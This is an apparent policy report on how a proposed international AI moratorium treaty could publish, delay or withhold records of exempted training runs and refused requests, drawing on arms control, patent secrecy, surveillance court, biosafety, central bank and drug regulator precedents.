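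There seems to be no public record of a leak from New START's detailed database. But the treaty had only two members, each with satellites and a strong interest in keeping its own data secret, so this is weak evidence that a treaty with a hundred or more members could prevent leaks. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in March 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 and stopped sending data. The United States withheld its detailed data in response, but published its totals that May and asked Russia to do the same. The public figures had depended on the private exchange, so Russia's stopped when the exchange did.

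### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspection body. Since 1987 its members have exchanged yearly reports, known as confidence-building measures. These cover high-security laboratories, biological defence programmes, unusual disease outbreaks, relevant laws, past weapons programmes and vaccine factories. Each state decides whether to make its report public or share it only with other members.

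Roughly 100 of the treaty's nearly 190 members have submitted a report in recent years, and fewer than half of those have made it public. The United States has published its reports since 2010. Outsiders can see which states have submitted a report even when they cannot read it. The European and American rules on training runs do not provide this useful information.

The reports are weak evidence because nobody checks them. The Soviet Union submitted them in the late 1980s while running a huge secret biological weapons programme. Russia admitted in its 1992 report that offensive research had continued until that March. Openness has not settled disputes either. In 2022, Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of running a military biological programme in Ukrainian laboratories. Both denied it, and a formal meeting of the treaty's members ended without agreement.

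### One exempted run, document by document

Suppose a French company obtains an exemption to train a model that predicts how antibodies bind to viruses. The run uses 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP on 2,000 H100 chips and takes about 44 days. An AI treaty that followed these precedents might divide the paperwork as follows.

| Document | Closest precedent | Who could read it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of the exemption: developer, general ground, size limit, expiry date | New START totals | Public |
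| Inspectors' conclusion on whether the run kept to its terms | Public safeguards conclusions | Public |
| Application: exact purpose, planned FLOP, number of chips | Chemical declarations | All member states |
| Full inspection report | OPCW inspection reports | Technical body and France; others with a specific need |
| Plan of the site and its security | New START site diagrams | Technical body and France |
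| Tests for dangerous abilities | Analysis of chemical samples | Technical body; summary for member states |
| Training code, data and checkpoints | Process diagrams kept at the factory | Inspectors, on site only |

The hardest decision is who should see the application. Other states need to know the exact purpose of the run to notice if the company diverts it, but any of a hundred or more governments could pass that information to a company at home. OPCW rules suggest a compromise, since they allow the organisation to show outsiders a confidential document on a screen during a meeting without handing out copies. Delegates could read the purpose of the French run in the same way, though they might still pass on what they read without having a file to forward.

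The first two rows give the public more information than the chemical treaty would, since the OPCW would not normally publish anything about a named company without its government's consent. New START is the better model because its text specified what either side could publish. An AI treaty could assign each type of document to a tier before anybody applies for an exemption. If France could choose the tier afterwards, it would have a strong incentive to choose one that protected a French company. Refused applications would need a tier as well. Export-control regimes usually circulate refusals among governments without publishing them.

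The MIRI draft would instead give the United States and China access to all these documents. Under the OPCW's need-to-know rule, a government does not get access to confidential information just because it is powerful. France would presumably prefer the OPCW's rule, because the company's strongest competitors are likely to be American or Chinese.

### Chips can be counted, but code can be copied

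Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that the comparison with nuclear technology is appealing because training the largest models takes huge, visible and expensive equipment. The AI chip supply chain is also more concentrated than the nuclear one. Each type of export-controlled dual-use nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. Belfield accepts that the case would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly or developers could spread training across many sites.

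This is a good argument for treating chips as New START treated missiles, with an identifying number for each one, a detailed private inventory and published totals. It is a much weaker argument for treating the contents of a training run that way, because somebody who copied the final checkpoint would have the model itself, while somebody who stole New START's database would learn where the missiles were but would not have one. DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each, which would fit on a portable drive. The next inspection might also reveal that a warhead was missing, but copying a file leaves the original in place.

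Training methods are even harder to protect. An inspector can remember an idea after one reading, and no rule about storage devices or clothing will prevent that. Chemical inspectors learn trade secrets too, but a competitor who obtains a process diagram may need years to build a plant. An AI company that already has the chips could test a stolen method within days. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information through verification among the drawbacks of their plan. Some theorists argue more generally that inspection can leave a state vulnerable.

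The OPCW's annex requires secrecy agreements to last for five years after an employee leaves. Five years would be long enough to protect most training methods, which would be out of date by then. Enforcing the agreements would be harder, because an AI company could offer a former inspector far more than any pension the treaty body could withhold. Barring inspectors from working for developers for a year or two after they leave would help, as would letting very few people read the code. For the French run, two or three inspectors could read the code at the company's site, while other states relied on their written conclusion.

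## Recording exemptions that must stay secret

The French company's run would be fairly easy to list in public, because revealing that it exists would do no harm. Other governments might want exemptions for models that work with data on dangerous viruses, or for classified military models, which are harder to list. A dangerous subject is a fairly weak reason to hide a run completely, since the danger usually lies in the data and results. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, lists its grants in a searchable public database, including one titled "Transmissibility of Avian Influenza Viruses in Mammals".

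### Five ways to record one run

Suppose an American defence laboratory gets an exemption for a model that predicts how viruses might evade vaccines. The laboratory may use 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would take 5,000 H100s about twelve days.

A full entry would give the laboratory's name, the purpose, the permitted size and the dates. Outsiders could then look for all four abuses, but they would still need evidence from elsewhere about what the laboratory actually did.

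An entry that hid the operator's name would still give the run's purpose and size but identify the operator only as "a government laboratory". An engineer there could still notice if the run was larger than stated or had changed purpose. Outsiders mostly could not, because they would not know which site or model to compare with the entry. A second laboratory could also carry out a similar run without permission and, if somebody noticed, let people assume that the entry covered it. Readers might still guess the hidden name, since few organisations can train a very large model.

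A blank numbered entry might read "Exemption 27, granted 3 March 2030, details withheld". The date is its most useful part, because a government caught with an undeclared run could not invent an exemption afterwards if the list had no entry from the right time. The government could still cheat by registering a few spare blank entries in advance and assigning one to any run that was discovered. A cryptographic commitment, which fixes a document's contents without revealing them, would make this much harder.

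With a yearly count, the authority would report only that it had granted, say, fourteen exemptions, two of them secret. This would expose an undeclared run only if the count of secret exemptions were zero and somebody found a secret run. The last option is to leave secret exemptions out of the public record entirely, including the totals.

| Public record | Undeclared run | Oversized run | Diverted run | Favouritism |
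|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full entry | Yes, with outside evidence | Yes, if chips and dates are known | Partly, if the purpose is specific | Partly, across many entries |
| Operator hidden | Rarely | To insiders | To insiders | Only between types of purpose |
| Numbered blank entry | If no number fits the run's date | No | No | No |
| Yearly count | Only if the count is zero | No | No | Only as a crude trend |
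| No trace | No | No | No | No |

In every case except the last, the authority could keep a complete file for inspectors or other governments, with tiered access like that in the arms control treaties.

### Counting secret patents

The United States has counted secret inventions for decades. When the head of an interested agency decides that publishing an invention would harm national security, the Commissioner for Patents must issue a secrecy order (Federal Register, 2025). While the order is in force, the patent office neither publishes the application nor grants a patent. Orders last a year, but officials renew most of them repeatedly.

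The Federation of American Scientists, which has obtained such figures through freedom of information requests, reports that 5,445 orders were in effect at the end of the 2013 fiscal year. The total reached 5,792 in 2018, and the video *Your patent sucks* gives a recent figure of 6,543.

Outsiders can check whether the published figures are consistent with each other. There were 5,680 orders in effect at the end of fiscal 2016, and the office imposed 132 and rescinded 28 in the following year, so the new total should have been 5,784. A different published total would have pointed to a mistake or a hidden change. But outsiders cannot check the three figures that go into the sum.

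The most useful detail is probably the number of "John Doe" orders, which are imposed on private inventors whose work had no government support. The Federation of American Scientists counted 39 new ones in fiscal 2017, and there were 18 in fiscal 2025. The Federation regards these orders as constitutionally suspect because they stop private citizens from speaking about their own inventions. An AI authority could count secret exemptions for companies separately from those for government laboratories. If the company share rose quickly, people would have some reason to ask whether firms were using national security to hide commercial projects.

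Beyond that, readers can learn little from the totals about whether the secrecy is justified. The federation called the 2013 statistics "opaque and unrevealing". When it asked whether anyone had patented the inventions released from secrecy in 2018, the patent office had no record of it.

### What the surveillance court counts

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides in secret whether the US government may spy on particular people or search their property for intelligence purposes. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities* explains that a 2015 law requires the office to publish each year how many applications the court grants, modifies or denies. These figures have a firmer basis than the patent figures, which are released only on request.

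The Department of Justice (2026) gives two sets of figures for 2025, and they leave quite different impressions. By its own count, the government filed 254 final applications. Of these, 250 asked for electronic surveillance. The court approved all 250 and modified eight of the orders. The administrative office instead counted 257 proposed applications:

| Outcome of proposed applications, 2025 | Number |
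|---|---|
| Granted | 157 |
| Modified | 82 |
| Denied in part | 15 |
| Denied in full | 3 |

The gap arises because the government must submit a draft at least seven days before it wants a ruling. If the judges object, its lawyers can amend or withdraw the draft, so the final count makes approval look easy. An AI authority that counted only final decisions would look similarly lenient. If it really were lenient, it could hide this by claiming that it had settled every difficulty informally.

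The counting method also affects comparisons over time. The court denied 26 applications in full in 2017, compared with 21 in the roughly forty years before, according to The Washington Times (2018). Some of that increase may come from the newer practice of counting drafts.

A count of orders can also hide how much they cover. Under a power called Section 702, the court approves categories of foreign surveillance rather than individual targets, and a year's approvals have covered more than 200,000 people. The ODNI, the office that coordinates American intelligence agencies, reported only three such orders in its latest period, while the number of targets rose. The MIRI draft treaty would create the same problem, because one carveout can cover dozens of training runs. A yearly count should therefore include the number of runs and their total compute as well as the number of decisions.

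The department publishes only ranges for the number of people targeted under individual surveillance orders. In 2025, between 500 and 999 people were targeted, of whom between zero and 499 were "United States persons" (mostly citizens and permanent residents). There would be far fewer AI exemptions, so the ranges would have to be narrower to be of any use.

### Exceptions to the virus pause

In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the US government paused funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. Scientists call such work gain-of-function research. The head of a funding agency could exempt a project that was urgently necessary for public health or national security.

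NIH initially identified 18 affected projects, according to ASPR, the emergency-preparedness arm of the US health department. The number later grew to 21, and ten of them received exceptions. NIH's director, Francis Collins, gave these totals to the New York Times in December 2017, just as the pause was ending, as reported in Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*. There appears to be no official register of the ten exceptions with the reasons for each.

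Even this crude figure shows that nearly half the affected projects were allowed to continue despite the pause. It would have been much more useful in 2015, when critics could still have challenged the exceptions.

The figure also leaves out projects that officials decided the pause did not cover. In 2016 NIH staff questioned a proposal by EcoHealth Alliance, an American nonprofit, to build hybrid coronaviruses and test whether they could infect animals and human cells. A committee concluded that the pause did not apply. *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know, describes these discussions, which became public through a records lawsuit. If an AI register recorded only exemptions, a friendly authority could keep a run off the list by ruling that it didn't need one.

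### The secret review board

When the pause ended, the health department set up a review group for experiments expected to create or use enhanced pandemic pathogens. In 2018 it approved two bird flu projects. The public found out early the next year, when the journal Science reported the approvals.

Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard, and Tom Inglesby, of Johns Hopkins University, objected in the Washington Post on 27 February 2019 that officials had announced neither the approvals nor their reasons for them (quoted in KFF's *U.S. Government Must Be Transparent, Involve Public Discussion*). They thought this betrayed the government's duty to involve the public in decisions that put lives at risk.

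Collins replied six days later that the reviews were secret to protect confidentiality and to let reviewers criticise proposals candidly (NIH, 2019). He pointed out that the public could look up any project once NIH had funded it, and promised that the health department would link to projects approved by the new group. Officials soon publicised the two projects but not the risk reviews, according to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *After criticism, federal officials to revisit policy for reviewing risky virus experiments*.

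Protecting reviewers' candour is reasonable, but it mainly justifies hiding who said what. Inglesby and Lipsitch (2020), in *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*, called for disclosure of the reviewers' identities, the government's estimate of risks and benefits, and any dissenting views before any money was paid. They accepted confidentiality for ordinary grant reviews because a bad choice only wastes money that could have gone to better science, whereas a pandemic would harm people who had no part in the decision. They would let officials omit some experimental details to protect researchers' competitive position, but put public safety ahead of trade secrets.

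The government now describes four reviewed projects in ASPR's *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*, the two from 2018 and one each from 2019 and 2024. The group judged the high-risk parts of the later two unacceptable. For the 2024 project, the page gives little beyond the year and the outcome, because NIH does not publish proposals it has not funded. That is close to a numbered blank entry, but it still shows that the group sometimes rejects proposed work.

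*High Risk Research* (2026), a report by GAO, which does audits for Congress, found that health agencies shared much more information with other parts of the government than with the public. Officials at the Food and Drug Administration told GAO that they did not publish the information because no rule required it. Officials at two other agencies supported releasing totals, including the number of projects rejected because of risk. GAO recommended in 2023 that the department describe its reviewers' expertise, but the department had not done so by December 2025.

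### The policy in 2026

An executive order of May 2025 suspended federally funded "dangerous" gain-of-function research. Agencies had to notify the White House science office of any exceptions, according to PolicyRisk. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that about 40 projects, roughly half of them on tuberculosis, were still suspended in September 2026.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 20 July, replaced the earlier review system. It bans federal funding for the dangerous category of research. A single board will review borderline projects and publish a yearly report on its recommendations. The report must omit information that might compromise national security, laboratory safety, business secrets or personal details.

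Agency heads can ask for a fast review, normally finished within 30 days, of research critical to national security. If the board withheld the details of such a project, it is unclear whether its public report would still count the project, creating something like a blank entry, or leave no trace of it. The policy gave agencies until 18 October to set up the board, so a first report is unlikely before 2027.

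According to 虎嗅网, Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter oversight, said the policy could turn out too lax or too strict. The wording on publication has the same weakness, because the board could use the exceptions to withhold a few technical details or almost everything.

### Should any exemption leave no trace?

The best argument for leaving no public trace of a secret exemption is that even a count can reveal a programme. One more secret patent among 6,500 goes unnoticed, but if an AI authority reported no secret exemptions for three years and then reported one, foreign intelligence services would start looking for the site. The chips for a 5,000-chip training run might fit in a modest building that nobody had thought to watch. Discovery could lead to theft or sabotage, or persuade a rival to begin its own programme. Inglesby and Lipsitch warn that classified virus experiments may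 worry other countries because they are done in secret. A bare count could cause the same worry without giving those countries any information to ease it.

Publishing a range would help, because a report of "zero to four" secret exemptions every year would look the same with or without the laboratory's model. But the authority could then never show that there had been none, and the range could conceal up to four improper exemptions.

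The argument against keeping no record of an exemption is that outsiders could not tell the exempt run from a violation. Suppose a defector reveals the defence laboratory's run, and Washington replies that it was exempt. If the register had a dated blank entry backed by a sealed file, inspectors could compare the file with the run. With no record, other countries would have only Washington's word, and no more reason to believe it if it were true. Every government could make the same excuse, so the absence of an entry would no longer be evidence that a run lacked an exemption, even for ordinary commercial runs.

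A private record shared between rivals would solve part of this problem. Under the MIRI draft, China would see the American exemption and would not mistake the run for cheating, but other members and the public would have no such assurance.

For any treaty with many members, the case against leaving secret exemptions off the register seems stronger than the case for it. A dated blank entry reveals that something secret exists, but not where it is or what it does. A government that finds even this too dangerous is asking the others to trust it entirely. The authority would also need to review regularly whether each entry must stay blank. Yearly renewal alone would probably achieve little, given how routinely American officials renew patent secrecy orders.

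## Publishing details after a delay

The authority can fill in a blank or partial entry later, when the details have lost most of their value to rivals and thieves. A treaty could set the date in three ways. A fixed delay lasts a set number of months from a date such as the start of the run. An event-based delay lasts until an event such as the model's launch or the exemption's expiry. A renewable delay has an end date that the authority can postpone, but only if it publishes its reasons.

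Patent offices, the American central bank and the registries of clinical trials already use delays like these.

### Patent applications

A patent application describes an invention in enough detail for others to copy it. Most patent offices keep it secret for 18 months from the earliest filing date, then publish it whether or not they have granted the patent. The Netherlands adopted early publication first. Denmark, Finland, Norway, Sweden and Germany followed in 1968 and France in 1969, according to IPWatchdog's *Pre-Grant Publication* (2016), which opposes the practice. The United States adopted it for applications filed from 29 November 2000 (USPTO (2000)).

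The 18-month delay fits the patent calendar, and there is little sign that anyone chose it by studying how long an invention stays valuable. An inventor has twelve months after a first filing to apply in other countries and keep the original date, and publication comes six months after that deadline. Many applications are therefore published quite soon after an office receives them. IPWatchdog's *The Myth of the 18-Month Delay in Publishing Patent Applications* (2015) found that over half of the applications published in the United States in June 2015 had been on file for less than a year.

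The delay protects inventors only partly. In the European Patent Office's *Report on the EPO Consultation of European Users on the Tegernsee Studies* (2013), 48 percent of respondents said somebody had copied or designed around their invention after publication. Even so, 80 percent thought the delay was reasonable for applicants. Only 63 people and organisations answered this part of the survey, and the office warned that they were not representative.

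American applicants who seek no foreign patents may opt out and keep the application secret until the office grants the patent. Only about 15 percent of eligible applicants did so for successful applications filed between late 2000 and 2005. Applicants in computing and communications chose secrecy about twice as often as those in chemistry.

*Patent Publication and Innovation* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2023) treats the United States' move to earlier publication of patent applications as a natural experiment, comparing American patents with "twin" European patents that the change did not affect. After the change, other inventors cited the American patents more often and sooner, and very similar patents overlapped less, which suggests that companies were wasting less money on duplicate research. The firms that had the most to learn from earlier publication also spent more on research.

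This is good for patent policy but rather worrying for a moratorium, because it means competitors read what an office publishes and act on it. Training methods also often lack the legal protection that a patent gives, so the success of the 18-month rule is weak evidence that developers could accept delayed publication.

### Loans from the Federal Reserve

American banks can borrow from the Federal Reserve through its discount window, but they have long been reluctant to do so because borrowing may make a bank look weak and frighten its depositors. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires the Fed to name the borrowers after a delay. The Fed names discount-window borrowers about two years after the loan, and borrowers from an emergency lending programme one year after the programme's authorisation ends (Federal Reserve (2020)).

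The Fed opened one such programme in March 2023, after Silicon Valley Bank failed. According to Bloomberg News' *Fed to Publish New Emergency Loan Totals This Week Without Naming Names* (2023), the Fed would publish total lending every week but did not have to name any bank for two years, since the programme was due to run for one year and the names could stay secret for another year after that. Congress gets details much sooner, because a law reproduced by FindLaw requires the Fed to send two committees its justification for emergency lending, along with the size and duration of the loans, within seven days.

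The Fed's lending programme is the most useful precedent for an AI register, because the public learned at once that the lending was happening and how large it was, while the names of the banks were due to be published much later. But extending the programme would also have extended the secrecy, a weakness that an AI treaty should avoid.

It is hard to tell whether two years is long enough to protect the banks. The Fed redesigned the discount window in 2003 to make healthy banks less reluctant to borrow, and Federal Reserve (2024) reports signs that this worked in the early years. Banks were therefore reluctant well before Dodd-Frank, and those that avoid the window today may fear immediate rumours more than publication two years later.

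### Clinical trial results

An American trial sponsor can delay the one-year deadline for posting results if its product is not yet approved and it certifies that it is still developing the product and may seek approval. According to the National Library of Medicine, which runs the registry, the results are then due 30 days after the earliest of several events, such as the product's approval, and at most two years after the certification. A sponsor that certifies on the last permitted day could therefore wait three years. Many products never win approval, and without the two-year limit their results could stay secret permanently.

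Sponsors can also ask in writing for an extension if they show good cause, and the registry may display these requests. This is fairly close to a delay that can be renewed only if the reasons are published.

The European Union used to let sponsors defer publication of some documents on its clinical trial portal for up to seven years after a trial ended. The European Medicines Agency's *Launch of revised CTIS transparency rules* (2024) announced that these deferrals would end on 18 June 2024. In exchange, the agency limited the number of documents it publishes (Mondaq). Some documents now come out later than the old standard date, but sponsors cannot postpone them any further (JD Supra).

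The agency wanted to give patients information earlier and to simplify the system for sponsors, who had been combining deferrals with redactions. Its decision suggests that a short list of documents with firm dates is easier to run than a long list with negotiable dates. It is not evidence that deferral had failed to protect commercial secrets.

### How long an AI secret lasts

A training method loses value to its owner as other developers catch up. We can estimate how long this takes by comparing the leading models with open-weight models, whose parameters anybody can download. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and looked for the last date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. The average lag was four months, or six if the open model's estimated ability had to be higher than the leading model's. Both figures may be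 too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and leading companies do not release all their best models.

Other estimates are mostly longer. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found in May that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. On the tests DeepSeek had chosen, the gap looked more like two months. For hacking skills, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months in October, and the UK's AI Security Institute found four to seven in August (Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026)). Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says Chinese models may be up to nine months behind.

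These figures measure ability, which only roughly indicates how long a secret lasts. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 models and found that higher training compute explains 80 to 90 percent of the performance differences at the frontier. A follower may therefore lag because it lacks chips rather than ideas, in which case knowing a rival's method would help it less than the lag suggests. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* offers some support for this. It informally estimates that the knowledge a person gains by working inside an AI company is worth about as much as knowing now everything outsiders will know about AI in 2.5 months.

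On the other hand, a moratorium might make secrets last longer. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 distinguishes two lags: how long ago the leader had the follower's present ability, and how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present ability. The published estimates measure the first, but the second determines how long a secret keeps its value. If the treaty stopped followers from doing their own large runs, they might take much longer than eight months to catch up with an exempted model. Four to eight months after release is therefore reasonable only as a working range.

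### The chance to stop a run

Inspectors can stop an abusive run only while it is going on. Recent large runs have often taken up to about 90 days. After a run ends, the authority could still block the model's release or order the developer to delete it, but the authority would have to find every copy.

Let R be the length of the run, P the time between its end and the model's release, and L the time followers then need to catch up. If the developer uses a new method, the delay must last at least R + P + L from the start of the run to protect the method fully. To leave any chance of stopping the run, the delay must be shorter than R. No delay can meet both conditions, because P + L is greater than zero. Epoch AI finds that training runs have lengthened by a factor of 1.2 a year since 2010, but longer runs would not help, because a larger R raises both limits equally.

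The table shows what would be lost under partial protection, assuming that the run lasts three months, the release follows two months later, and the secret loses value at a steady rate from the start of the run until followers catch up.

| Publication after start of run | Share of run still to come | Secret's value left, 4-month lag | Secret's value left, 8-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 100% | 100% | 100% |
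| 1 month | 67% | 89% | 92% |
| 2 months | 33% | 78% | 85% |
| 3 months | 0% | 67% | 77% |
| 6 months | 0% | 33% | 54% |
| 9 months | 0% | 0% | 31% |
| 13 months | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A three-month delay would be a poor compromise, because outsiders would lose any chance to stop the run and the developer would still lose at least two thirds of the secret's value.

The chance to intervene is shorter than the run, because people need time to notice a problem and act on it. The French company's antibody model takes 44 days to train. If its entry appeared on day 14, and outsiders then took two weeks to raise a concern and inspectors took another week to act, only nine days of training would remain. The defence laboratory's twelve-day run would end before its entry appeared.

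The authority should therefore publish the fact that a run will take place before training starts, just as sponsors should register a clinical trial before it begins. It can withhold the technical details until followers have had time to catch up. Publishing the details late cannot stop a run, but it can still reveal that a developer exceeded its limit or that the authority favoured certain companies. The prospect of exposure may deter some of them. Inspectors would need the full file from the start, much as Congress gets early information about the Fed's emergency loans.

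If a developer uses only methods from a model that it released a year ago, followers have probably caught up already, and the authority could publish most of the technical details at once. Details of a narrow model may need to stay secret for longer than the table suggests, since the lag estimates come from general-purpose models. The French company might want to hide its exact target until it had patented an antibody, which could take longer than it takes followers to catch up with a chatbot.

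### Choosing a date and keeping to it

The model's launch is a natural time to publish the details, since rivals can then test the model for themselves. But the developer chooses the launch date, and may keep the model for internal use indefinitely or argue that a preview for a few customers was not a launch. A treaty would therefore need to set a maximum delay, as there is for trial results, perhaps twelve months after the run ends. On the table's assumptions, followers catch up six to ten months after the run, so this limit would leave a small margin of two to six months.

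Critics could fairly call any such delay arbitrary when AI moves so fast. The research firm SemiAnalysis found that open models took about sixteen months to match GPT-3.5 Turbo, from March 2023 to July 2024. DeepSeek-V3 then nearly matched GPT-4o after only seven months. But Epoch AI's average lag rose from three months in its 2025 analysis to four in 2026.

Setting the wrong ceiling would do limited harm, as long as the run was already public knowledge. If followers caught up five months after the run ended, a twelve-month ceiling would hide the details for seven months longer than necessary. That would weaken accountability, but nobody would have lost the chance to stop the run. The authority could review the ceiling every year against new estimates of the lag and apply any change only to later exemptions. Patent offices have kept the same 18-month delay for drugs and software, and most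 users seem to find this tolerable.

A more serious problem is that governments tend to extend secrecy, as American officials do with patent secrecy orders. Having to argue for an extension in public probably discourages some requests. South Korea is the only state that has asked to extend a chemical exemption under the Stockholm Convention, although many other states may never have needed their exemptions.

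If the details were published automatically unless the authority voted to withhold them, a government that wanted more secrecy would have to win that vote. The government whose company or laboratory did the run should not take part. Each extension of the delay should cover particular details, not the whole entry, and the register should show how many extensions there had been. A cryptographic commitment made at the start of the run could prove that nobody had changed the details since.

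The published reasons might cite national security in the same words every time. Readers would learn little from them, but they could see, for example, that a laboratory was on its fourth extension for a model that the rest of the industry had overtaken years ago. A firm limit on the number of extensions would be better still, but governments with military programmes would probably refuse to sign a treaty that applied it to them.

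## Publishing refusals and the reasons for decisions

A register of exemptions lists only successful requests. Suppose two authorities each publish ten exemptions in a year. One received eleven requests and refused one, while the other received a hundred and refused ninety. Both registers have ten entries, although the first authority approved 91 percent of requests and the second approved 10 percent.

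A denial record, which shows that the authority refused an exemption, can contain up to three facts: that a request failed, who made it, and why it failed. The first is enough to work out the approval rate. Names would also show which applicants succeed most often. If American and Chinese companies made 20 of 100 requests and received nine exemptions, while everyone else made 80 and received one, their success rates would be 45 percent and about 1 percent. Readers would need the reasons to tell whether this was favouritism or whether the other applicants had riskier plans or weaker security.

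The approval rate can mislead too. A strict authority with clear rules might receive only eleven requests because hopeless applicants don't bother.

### The FDA's rejection letters

When the FDA decides that it cannot approve a drug in its current form, it sends the company a "complete response letter", which describes the problems and often suggests how to fix them. *CRLs Today, (Potential) Lawsuits Tomorrow* (Dickos, Butler and Wicks, 2025) explains that a 1985 rule bars the agency from revealing even that an unapproved application exists, unless that is already public.

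Companies could therefore choose what to tell investors. In 2015, FDA researchers compared 61 letters with the companies' press releases. The releases included only 93 of the agency's 687 reasons, according to Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*. Companies mentioned 30 of 191 concerns about efficacy and 22 of 150 about safety (RAPS's *FDA researchers make case for more transparency*), leaving out 85 percent of these concerns overall. When the FDA called for a new clinical trial, companies left that out about 40 percent of the time.

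Companies disclosed even less when the FDA declined to review an application at all. Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) found in *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* that companies disclosed 16 of 103 such refusals and 35 of the 644 reasons for them.

On 10 July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 complete response letters, after removing trade secrets and confidential commercial information. *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy* (Wicks and Butler, 2025) pointed out that most were already public. All of them concerned drugs that the FDA later approved, so the batch left out every applicant that never succeeded and was a poor guide to the agency's strictness.

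That September the FDA added 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications, left the company names in and promised to release future letters promptly. According to *FDA releasing CRLs for unapproved drugs and biologics* (Jungman, 2025), roughly two dozen of the letters were the first public sign that the application existed. Dickos and colleagues noticed that the agency routinely removed descriptions of manufacturing problems but left in most of its clinical and statistical criticism, which could show competitors how to avoid the same mistakes. The agency also removed the names of the officials who signed the letters, citing an exemption for trade secrets, which would not normally include an official's name.

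An unnamed drug company petitioned against the policy in April 2026. According to *CRL Release Update* (Dickos and Butler, 2026), its lawyers had examined 127 letters about unapproved drugs and found that at least 36 revealed a previously unknown application. They argued that rivals could use expensive lessons without paying for them, and that bad publicity might lead a company to give up on a drug. They wanted the FDA to stop publishing the letters, or at least to let companies see the proposed redactions and object before publication.

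The FDA paused publication that month, then posted 14 new letters in July (Fierce Biotech, *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters*). In October it restated its commitment to openness (FDA, 2026, *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger*). By 12 November it appeared to have stopped publishing them again (Liu, 2026, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*).

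The policy has been fragile partly because no law clearly requires it. Marty Makary, the commissioner who championed it, asked Congress for explicit authority to publish but has since left. An AI treaty would do better to require the publication of refusals in its text than to leave the decision to the director-general. It would also need to fund the work. An earlier commissioner, Scott Gottlieb, decided against publishing the letters and later explained that the obstacle was the number of staff needed to redact them, not opposition from industry.

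### Europe publishes withdrawals as well

EU law requires every refusal of a medicine under the central procedure to be published with the reasons. According to its *What we publish on medicines and when*, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) issues questions and answers on the Friday after its expert committee meets. A full assessment report follows two weeks after the European Commission makes the refusal final.

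The agency does much the same when a company withdraws its application. It publishes the company's withdrawal letter with questions and answers, and normally adds an assessment report within three months. A company that expects a refusal can withdraw first. *Clinical evidence deficiencies drive CHMP negative opinions and pre-opinion withdrawals* (Pennings, Boruah and Zwiers, 2026) covers 47 unsuccessful applications for new medicines between 2021 and 2025. The committee had rejected 16 and companies had withdrawn the other 31, so a list of refusals alone would have missed two thirds of them. An AI register should therefore count withdrawn requests too, much as the American surveillance court's figures include drafts, and preferably show how far each request had got before withdrawal.

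Outsiders can also compare a company's explanation for withdrawing with the agency's view of the drug. In *Critical analysis of withdrawn drug applications in marketing authorization procedures*, Hitsch and Seifert (2026) examined all 330 withdrawals that the agency published from 2006 to 2024. The agency's experts had not recommended approval in 288 cases. The companies blamed the agency's actual or expected evaluation in 247 cases and marketing strategy in 49. The comparison is rough, but these companies, which knew that the agency would publish its own account, seem to have been far more candid than the American ones were in their press releases.

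Some regulators are less open. Germany's Paul-Ehrlich-Institut, which regulates vaccines and biological medicines, publishes refusals with reasons but does not explain withdrawals, because it regards them as commercial decisions made for reasons it does not know. Health Canada approved 257 of the 272 new drugs it considered between December 2015 and the end of 2022. In 11 cases the company withdrew after officials found problems that would have prevented approval, and *New drug submissions in Canada* found that these companies generally gave few or no details. Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, refused in its *FOI 23 834 response* to identify withdrawn applications or refusals under appeal, because it saw no public interest that outweighed the harm of alerting competitors.

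### Export refusals that only governments see

A buyer who is refused sensitive equipment in one country can try another. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, 48 governments that coordinate their controls on nuclear exports, tries to prevent this with denial notices, which the public does not see. If Germany stops a company from selling a precision machine tool to a suspicious buyer, it notifies the other members, who should consult Germany before approving essentially the same sale. They may still approve it, since each government makes its own decision.

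EU states notify one another when they refuse an arms export. A state that wants to approve a sale that another refused within the past three years must first consult that state, and must explain its reasons in detail if it approves the sale. The states must keep refusals confidential and may not use them for commercial advantage, such as by offering to supply the customer who was refused.

The EU's yearly public reports on arms exports give the number of refusals for each destination and the grounds for them. The eight numbered grounds include human rights (number two) and the risk that the buyer will pass the weapons on (number seven). A reader can learn that EU states refused several licences for exports to a country on human rights grounds, but not who applied or what they wanted to sell. For dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, the public gets little more than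 totals.

Under the MIRI draft treaty, a single body grants exemptions, so a developer could not look for a more lenient regulator in another country. The developer could still reapply through a subsidiary, or present a rejected medical model as a safety evaluation. Repeat requests would be a much worse problem if a later treaty left exemptions to national authorities. In either case, confidential notices of refusals would let officials spot most repeat requests without telling the public anything.

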